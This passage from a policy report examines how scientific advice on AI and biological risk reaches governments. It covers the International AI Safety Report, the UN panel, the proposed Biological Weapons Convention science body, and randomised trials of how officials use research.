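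The writers had full discretion over the content, although their secretariat is partly inside the UK's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. Company review is a sensible way to check facts, but a government that distrusts Britain or the AI companies may doubt the report's independence.

### One biological finding at four lengths

Officials can read as much of the report as they have time for. It has a one-page list of key developments, a three-page executive summary, a box of key information at the start of each section, and the full sections. The section on biological and chemical risks is about seven pages long. The table shows how one finding, on whether AI helps novices make weapons, changes between these versions.

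| Version | What a reader learns about help to novices |
|---|---|
| Full section | One recent study found substantial help with stand-in tasks. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small, had possibly unrepresentative participants and soon went out of date. A further study had not yet reported. |
| Key information box | AI matches or beats experts on many relevant tests, but the effect on real risk is very uncertain. Companies could not exclude that some models might "meaningfully assist" novices. |
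| Executive summary | AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions. Companies added safeguards because they could not exclude that models might "assist" novices. It is hard to tell how far material barriers still hold attackers back. |
| Key developments | Concern has grown. Companies' tests could not rule out that new models might "meaningfully help" novices. |

Every version is accurate, but the two shortest replace the mixed experimental results with a description of what companies did. An official who reads only the executive summary will not learn that studies have had conflicting results, and could easily take "could not exclude" to mean that someone found evidence of danger. The full section makes clear that the companies acted as a precaution.

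The executive summary also omits the word "meaningfully". A library can assist a novice, so the shorter wording describes a much lower level of help than the companies were worried about.

The executive summary's paragraph on biology also leaves out biological design tools, and that omission probably matters more. The full section cites a study that judged 23% of the highest-performing tools to have high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about one in seven of the leading tools were both risky and free for anyone to download. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 tools. A minister who read only the three-page summary would think mainly about chatbots, and one more sentence about design tools could have prevented that.

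The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it missed the two trials of AI help for novices that came out in February 2026, the same month as the report. One of them, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, appears to be the study that Bengio and colleagues were waiting for. An annual report will often miss studies like this, which is a good argument for interim updates.

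### No recommendations, and no American signature

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report to help officials with what they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report does not recommend a way to resolve this dilemma. On biology, it describes a "difficult choice" for officials between restricting openly available tools and supporting their development for good purposes.

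In Pielke's terms, the writers are science arbiters more than honest brokers. They list measures that might reduce the danger, such as removing data on pathogens from training, screening DNA orders, developing broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and reducing the spread of germs indoors. But they don't compare these measures by cost, by which part of a government could order them, or by how much risk each would remove.

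At a discussion on February 20, 2026, Bengio suggested adding a layer of policy options, in which scientists would set out possible courses of action and their likely consequences without choosing one. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on the report, saw a gap between the evidence and legislation but wanted the report itself to stay with the evidence. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, said the gap matters to politicians because poorly targeted rules may give citizens a "false promise" of protection.

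The report avoids recommendations mainly to keep governments with different policies supporting the same text. This has worked with China, which nominated a panel member for the 2026 edition, but not with the United States. The 2025 edition named the US Commerce Department, but the United States is not on the list of countries that nominated members for 2026. Bengio confirmed that US officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they disliked the content or were simply withdrawing from international agreements, as the administration was doing elsewhere.

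Even when a report is written neutrally, its writers cannot control how governments and newspapers use it. Xu's article in the state-owned *China Daily* drew attention to the passages on China's AI safety framework and to the need for international coordination. The report did cover both, but a reader in Washington might have thought it was mostly about them.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

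The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates, considers governments' nominations and proposes 40 people, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Members come from every region and, according to UN India's *AI explained*, serve in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments.

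This gives the panel a stronger claim to represent the world than Bengio's writing team has, because countries that have no leading AI company and were not at Bletchley Park could vote on the panel's members.

The panel may assess evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, but it may not tell governments what to do. Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, explains that the panel's report avoids policy recommendations so that its work does not become politicised. The panel's work also excludes military uses of AI. This limit is awkward for biology because the panel can presumably consider terrorists' use of chatbots, but a state laboratory using AI to develop biological weapons looks like a military matter.

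By early December 2026 the panel had produced one preliminary report. The United Nations (2026) released it on July 1, with a warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The timing of the preliminary report was good, because governments met in Geneva less than a week later for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the UN convened all 193 member states for it, and the United States took part at working level. Bommasani had thought that the panel's role might be in jeopardy after President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025. The panel survived, but the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, was keeping some distance.

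Mila notes that the UN panel found the evidence on some subjects, including AI's effects on the economy and the environment, too uneven for firm conclusions. A panel that has to cover all of AI will have limited space for biology, and its members cannot all be experts on viruses. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by contrast, dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel.

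Bengio leads both efforts, co-chairing the UN panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. He also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 statement on AI and biology. This overlap makes it easier to divide up the work, but, as with the overlapping dialogues, it also means that similar conclusions from these groups are not fully independent.

### The missing science body of the Biological Weapons Convention

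The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons that the UN panel is least able to discuss. Its members hold a major review conference about every five years. In 2022 the conference decided to develop two new bodies, which it called "mechanisms". One would help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The other would review scientific developments and give member states "relevant advice", according to the decisions reprinted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The conference specified that the cooperation body should be open to every member state, but its decision on the science body left more room for disagreement.

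Governments have argued mainly over two designs:

- **Open to all.** Any member state could send experts. Small and poor countries would not have to trust others to speak for them, and more governments would learn the science by taking part. But a body that could include people from more than 180 countries would be slow, and many of the experts would probably be officials defending a national position.
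- **Limited membership.** A few dozen specialists would serve, chosen for their knowledge and for a balance of regions. They could work faster and write more clearly. But most countries would have nobody in the room, and some would suspect that the members reflected the interests of richer states.

A hybrid could let everyone attend open discussions while a smaller committee writes the reports. In August 2025 the talks' chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, made a proposal that borrowed from the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 25 members serve as individuals. The board is an encouraging precedent because many of the same governments already accept its advice on chemistry.

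*The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025), by CBW Events, an organisation that follows the negotiations, reports that delegates then discussed what "consensus" should mean in the new body's reports. If it means that nobody objects, one expert could stop the body from telling governments that AI had made a certain kind of attack easier. If it means general agreement, with objections printed alongside, governments would get the advice and could judge the objections for themselves. Under the first definition, the US biosecurity board would have given no advice on one of the bird flu papers, because its members split their vote.

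Member states also have to agree by consensus to create the body, so any one of them can delay it, including for reasons unrelated to science. The working group negotiating this has seven topics to settle. CBW Events reported in 2025 that Meyer had moved the two mechanisms, for science advice and for cooperation, into a parallel track separate from the main text. Handling them together may help countries trade one for the other, but a dispute over cooperation can then delay the science advice.

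Progress in 2026 was slow. In February, Russia's delegation suggested that the group was only giving the text a "first reading", although this was its eighth session. Meyer firmly rejected that and was visibly frustrated at times, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). The session ended the next day with a procedural report and a new draft decision from the chair.

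NTI's *Risky Business* reports that delegations made further progress on several issues at the ninth session in August but still disagreed over transfer controls. Some countries prioritized easier access to biological materials, technology and expertise, while others wanted to protect their right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons. NTI doubted that the group had done enough to finish on schedule. On the last two days of the session, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the convention's small support unit held discussions on how a lasting advisory body might work (UNIDIR, 2026).

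The tenth session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, and was due to last five days. In a video message, Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for cooperation and no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

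If governments do create the body, they will have to decide how much of its time it should spend on AI. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that biological threats now include attacks on agriculture and materiel as well as risks that AI makes worse, and that efforts to strengthen the convention must cover the full range. A body set up in response to alarm about chatbots could neglect crop diseases, which might be more urgent for many of its members.

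### What governments gain and lose with each design

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Proposed convention body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role | Commissioned it and nominate reviewers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Must all agree before it can exist |
| Policy advice | None | None | "Relevant advice", not yet defined |
| Output by early December 2026 | Two editions and two interim updates | One preliminary report | None |
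| Biology | One section among many | One subject among many, without military uses | Its whole purpose |

So far, governments have received less from the reports and panels over which they had more say. Three cases are too few to prove that government control is the cause, and countries were quarrelling over the convention long before anyone proposed a science body. But the pattern makes sense, because Bengio could publish in February 2026 without the United States, while under the convention's rules an American or Russian objection would have been enough to stop him.

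Speed also has a drawback. No government has to answer for the International AI Safety Report, so none has to explain why it ignored a finding. By contrast, Bommasani writes that governments treat an endorsed IPCC summary as having some binding force in climate negotiations, because they are not supposed to reopen its contents there.

Agreement can also make a text less clear. The IPCC addresses this by using standard terms for ranges of probability and describing alternative interpretations where scientists disagree. Bommasani still acknowledges the criticism that panels seeking consensus favour the expected outcomes that experts can agree on and play down extreme ones. In biology, the extreme outcome is a pandemic, the main reason senior officials are paying attention. A panel could reduce the problem by asking each member for a probability and publishing the spread, including the highest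 and lowest answers.

### Should research conferences lead instead?

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and member of the International AI Safety Report's writing group, separates three tasks: producing evidence, pulling it together, and getting scientists to agree on what it means. He thinks the Safety Report does the second task better than any other effort and should stick to it, because it already takes more than a hundred people many months. He thinks all these efforts leave out the third task, and he knew of no established process for it when he wrote, before the UN panel was formed.

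He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to take on that task. More than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He argues that summits of world leaders are too political, and contrasts Vice President Harris, who spoke in 2023 about the full range of AI's risks, with Vice President Vance, who told the 2025 summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. He proposes three inexpensive pilots: a working group that meets throughout the year, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and debates at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after the event.

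His choice of questions is good. He would start with which tests of AI models deserve trust, and which measurements should decide whether a law applies to a model. President Biden's 2023 order used computing power, and researchers still disagree about whether that is a reasonable stand-in for risk. He points out that even if scientists found they currently agreed on no biosecurity test, officials would learn not to write one into law, and funders would learn what to pay for.

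The proposal has several weaknesses, some of which Bommasani acknowledges. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from the AI industry, and many of its leaders and attendees work in industry. He believes the conference can handle this in much the same way as conflicts of interest in paper reviews, but that seems optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can pass one paper to somebody else, but a large share of the people voting on a test for dangerous models might work for companies whose models would have to pass it.

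Bommasani also expects some researchers to object that policy is not the conference's job, and others that the field is too divided. He answers the second group that climate scientists disagreed fiercely too, and reached consensus only through sustained effort. But governments were involved in the IPCC from the start, and he credits them with much of its credibility. A conference would have no officials to tell it which questions they have to decide this year, so it could easily produce a careful consensus on something no legislature was considering.

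NeurIPS also lacks many of the people needed to assess biological risk. It brings together computer scientists, statisticians and neuroscientists, but much of the dispute is about what happens in a virology laboratory. A survey asking attendees whether a beginner could grow a virus would mostly measure what AI researchers have heard, so the organisers would need to run that part with biosecurity specialists.

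Singapore's government brought researchers together in May 2026, and by July more than 100 contributors from 13 countries had agreed on a list of priorities for AI safety research. The resulting paper (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes a short guide for policymakers, sorted by policy area. Its section on biology and chemistry recommends uplift studies tied to practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, ways to remove dangerous knowledge durably from open models, and wider screening of DNA orders. The contributors included employees of American and Chinese companies. They probably found it easier to agree because they were choosing what to study, which places little burden on their employers, and did not have to say how high a threshold should be or who should enforce it.

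Bommasani warns that parallel efforts, usually harmless in research, can split a consensus. Singapore's exchange, the Safety Report and the UN panel are already running, so a conference would be a fourth such effort. It could do more good by answering a narrow question the others have left open, such as which biosecurity tests are valid, and passing the answer to them.

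## Trials of ways to bring research to legislators and officials

Governments and foundations pay for briefings, dialogues, fellowships and scientific reports expecting them to improve decisions, but few have tested this by experiment. The best evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers choose at random who receives research, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to receiving it. None of the trials below dealt with AI or biosecurity. Depending on the trial, researchers measured whether officials paid attention to research, changed their minds, changed what they wrote or changed a policy.

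### Attention

Many officials will make time for research if someone brings it to them. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues invited 881 randomly chosen Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on tax research during a 2016 convention. The session drew 37.9% of them, although they could have met other politicians instead and some never received the invitation because their contact details were out of date. In a separate experiment, Brazilian officials, most of them mayors, gave up lottery tickets worth roughly $36 on average to learn what one study had found about early childhood programmes.

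Congressional offices also ask for research when someone offers to find it. A pilot that matched researchers with ten offices produced 79 requests for evidence, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*.

Unsolicited email does much worse. For *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos emailed a survey to a list of 227,721 US local government employees in November 2025, and 0.7% responded. The researchers had to guess the email addresses, so many messages may never have arrived.

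### Beliefs

In the Brazilian experiment on early childhood programmes, 764 officials estimated how much such a programme would help children in their own municipality, saw the result of a real study and then estimated again. On average they moved their estimates substantially towards the study's result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. They gave larger studies more weight, but probably not enough. One study had 10.9 times as many participants as another, but officials gave it only about 1.8 times the weight relative to their earlier beliefs. Under the standard mathematical rule for revising beliefs, and some simplifying assumptions, they would have given it 10.9 times the weight.

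Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for particular biases among 400 respondents from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary programme, then saw invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with wide or narrow confidence intervals.

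Policymakers changed their estimates more in response to good news than to bad news. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of confidence intervals, although this result was weaker and often not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville estimated that, after reading six typical studies, someone with these biases would expect a programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points when the evidence justified 4.1, and would be too confident in that estimate. Researchers were not measurably less biased than policymakers, so the experts who write briefings may make the same mistakes as the officials who read them.

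Two results were more encouraging. Respondents took better account of precision when they saw the number of participants instead of a confidence interval. When they helped decide how to spend a small amount of real money, those who saw wide intervals gave 8.4 percentage points less to the programme and 5.7 points more to further research.

Officials may also understand a programme's effects without knowing what they are worth. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked federal employees for the most they would pay for various hypothetical programmes. The 192 participants came from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. When a programme's impact rose by 10%, the amount they would pay rose by only about 3.3%. The increase was about 5.9%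 when they saw two similar programmes side by side, and about 5.3% when a calculator showed the yearly cost per person affected. The calculator used only information that participants already had, so the difficulty of the arithmetic was at least part of the problem.

Spohn and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment as part of that November 2025 survey. They showed pairs of made-up programme evaluations to 1,713 local officials and staff, varied 15 features at random, and asked which programme, if any, each person would recommend. The table gives the resulting changes in the chance of a recommendation.

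| Comparison | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (not statistically significant) |

Participants also rated the method as sounder when the effect was large, even though nothing else about the study had changed, which Spohn and colleagues call a halo effect. Nakajima (2021) found something similar among US education officials, who preferred larger studies from places like their own but did not prefer experiments to observational studies. Only 2.5% of Spohn and colleagues' participants were elected, and people who answer a survey about evidence are probably more interested in it than most. Keeble's *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?* (2026)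 registers an international experiment on a closely related question.

How researchers expressed an effect also mattered. Officials were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when they saw the effect as a percentage change instead of a difference in percentage points. For example, the success rates for growing cells in Hong and colleagues' trial were 69% with AI and 55% without. An expert could accurately describe this as a difference of 14 percentage points or as "25% more likely to succeed", but the 25% figure will probably sound more alarming. It is safer to give officials both success rates so they can see the gap themselves.

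In a 2025 experiment, Vivalt, Coville and Kc found that policymakers would accept a programme whose estimated effect on enrolment was 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it (*Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*). According to World Bank slides, the sample was 156 officials and aid professionals at five workshops. Giving weight to the expert's advice may be sensible, since a local expert can know things that a study missed.

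In *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, Briscese and List (2024) showed policymakers that a popular savings incentive had not worked. The policymakers revised their views of the programme but also became less keen on running experiments. If officials react the same way to an uplift study that finds no uplift, they may stop paying for tests just as the models improve.

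### The wording of bills and posts

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports the best-known trial in the US Congress. In 2019 they randomly divided 96 congressional offices and, separately, 226 researchers into groups. A trained go-between asked each office in the main group what it needed to know about child and family policy, then arranged meetings with a team of suitable researchers. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

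About six months later, offices in the main group rated research 7% higher as a way of understanding issues. The two groups did not differ in their opinion of research as a direct basis for policy or as support for an argument. About 23% more of the matched offices introduced child and family bills that mentioned research.

That is an impressive result for Congress, but a bill counted if it cited a study or merely called for one. Crowley and colleagues did not test whether the evidence changed what the bills would do, or whether more of them became law. The matching programme also helped researchers keep up their contact with policymakers, which had fallen by the end of the trial among those who got only conventional training.

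Email was a cheaper approach and reached far more legislators. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial during the COVID-19 pandemic in which 3,034 state legislators on health committees, and their staff, received up to 75 emails each with short research summaries. Another 1,016 legislators received none. Those who received the emails published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language. The difference was small, an average of 1.59 posts against 1.36 over 16 months, and the study did not check whether the posts were accurate. The paper also mentions an earlier experiment in which a neutral technical briefing on a specific bill made legislators 60% more likely to support it.

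### Adopted policy

The trial of the Brazilian tax session is the strongest evidence that research can change policy. An instructor explained that reminder letters make more people pay their taxes, gave figures from several trials and handed out a short summary. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group used reminders. Attending the session raised that figure by about 10 percentage points, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 21. Being invited raised it by only about 4 points on average, because most invited mayors did not attend.

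Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without the evidence would have worked as well. They had also deliberately picked a policy that was cheap, easy and uncontroversial.

Governments often leave good evidence unused, even when they helped to produce it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023) followed up 73 trials in which 30 US cities had tested changes to letters, emails and similar messages. The cities had helped to design the trials, but they later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. They adopted 30% of the ideas that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had shown no benefit or had backfired, a difference that could easily be chance.

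Whether the city was already sending the message mattered much more. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing letters or emails but only 12% of new messages. Researchers and practitioners had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to inertia, because a city can edit a letter it already sends but has to find staff and money to start a new one. City employees who were asked what would help them adopt successful ideas ranked a decision-maker who made it a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. Because this was a follow-up study, existing and new messages may have differed in other ways, but the gap remained in comparisons of trials within the same city.

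### What people understand by "a real possibility"

Experts on AI and biology often express risk in words rather than numbers. The open letter of June 2026 described "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers facing attackers would erode. For *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), Andrew and Michael Mauboussin asked about 1,700 people to put numbers on such phrases. Most answers for "real possibility" fell between about 20% and 80%.

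Suppose, using invented figures, that a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent $300 million of harm if the barriers erode, but none if they do not. An official who reads "a real possibility" as 20% expects it to prevent $60 million of harm and turns it down. A colleague who reads the phrase as 80% expects $240 million and supports it. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above one in three, but neither official can tell from the phrase whether it is.

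The ratio between readers' estimates grows when a briefing combines such phrases. If it says there is a real possibility that the barriers erode, and then a real possibility that someone takes advantage, a reader who takes the phrase to mean 20% puts the chance of both at 4%, while one who takes it to mean 80% puts it at 64%.

Professionals also disagree about what expressions of probability mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of their leaders, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

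Official scales that assign probabilities to words help only if everyone uses the same one. The UN's climate panel defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, while American intelligence agencies use it for 55% to 80%. British intelligence uses "realistic possibility" for 40% to just under 50%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (David Budescu and colleagues, 2014) tested the climate panel's wording in 24 countries. Readers took the phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words.

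Some experts avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that officials will read too much into them. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested this on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). Those who saw numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering information. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident.

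Even without a well-founded figure for the chance of an attack, experts can estimate narrower quantities, such as how many novices will complete a laboratory task.

### How far this carries over to AI and biosecurity

The findings about interpretation probably carry over best to AI and biosecurity. They come from studies of different kinds of officials, in different countries and on different subjects, and at least some of the biases affected researchers too. It takes little effort to put numbers beside words, show options side by side and say how many people took part in a study.

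The adoption figures are a much weaker guide. A Brazilian mayor can order tax reminders and see within a year whether more people pay. An official who restricts access to a biological design tool may need several departments to agree and will have no such result to show. Inertia could easily be stronger in such a field, so advisers might get further by proposing a change to something the government already does, such as the federal DNA screening policy, than by proposing a new agency.

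The halo effect is more worrying when research is secret. The local officials at least had a description of each study's method. Senators who heard about Anthropic's confidential research in 2023 had less information to judge it by, which strengthens the case for an independent reviewer.

If one trusted adviser's recommendation can offset a sizeable difference in the data, whoever chooses the adviser may also determine the policy when experts disagree. An official could consult two advisers who disagree and ask them to write down the facts they both accept.

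### A feasible trial

Only a few dozen people in Washington or London make the most important decisions about AI and biology, which is too few for an ordinary trial. Trials in Congress have nearly the same problem. If researchers split 96 congressional offices evenly and 40% of the comparison group answered a question correctly, about 68% of the treatment group would have to do so for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

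State legislators and their staff are a better place to start. There are thousands of them, and states such as California and New York already regulate AI. Researchers could invite 900 to a session at a national conference. If attendance matched that of the Brazilian mayors, about 340 would come. Everyone would get a two-page summary of the same published uplift study, containing nothing hazardous, and chance would decide two things:

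- **Numbers or words.** Half would read a summary with ordinary phrases such as "no significant difference" and "may help". The other half would also see the number of participants, the success rates and the range of effects that the study could not rule out.
- **Conversation or reading.** Half of each group would spend 15 minutes questioning a specialist, and the rest would spend that time with additional written material.

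With about 170 people on each side of both comparisons, the trial could reliably detect an improvement from 40% to 55% in correct answers.

The researchers should score understanding rather than agreement, because counting support for regulation as success would test advocacy. Two specialists who disagree about the danger could write the questions and answers together. For example, they might ask whether Hong and colleagues' trial showed that AI does not help novices in the laboratory, which it was too small to show. Another question should test for the opposite mistake of thinking that the trial proved AI dangerous.

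| Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Requests for the full study or another conversation | Within a month |
| Belief | Correct answers, and participants' own probabilities | The same day and six months later |
| Wording | Whether bills, letters and hearing questions describe the evidence accurately, judged by people who do not know who was in which group | After a year |
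| Policy | Measures that participants introduced, changed or dropped, and their reasons | After two years |

The trial would be too small to show much about policy, so the researchers should treat that part as a set of case studies. If only half the participants answered again after six months, the trial could reliably detect a lasting improvement only if it were at least about 21 points. To study the wording of bills, the researchers could adapt the methods that Long, Green and colleagues developed for Congress in *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers' use of research evidence*, but they would need to add a check for accuracy.

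National agencies would need another design. Williamson's *Supporting Policy In Health with Research* describes a trial in six Australian health policy agencies that used a "stepped wedge", in which every agency eventually gets the programme, in a random order. The departments that deal with AI and biology could do the same with regular briefings from specialists. If a powerful new model came out halfway through, it would affect all the departments at once, and researchers could still compare those that had started the briefings with those still waiting. With so few departments, though, they would probably detect only a large effect.
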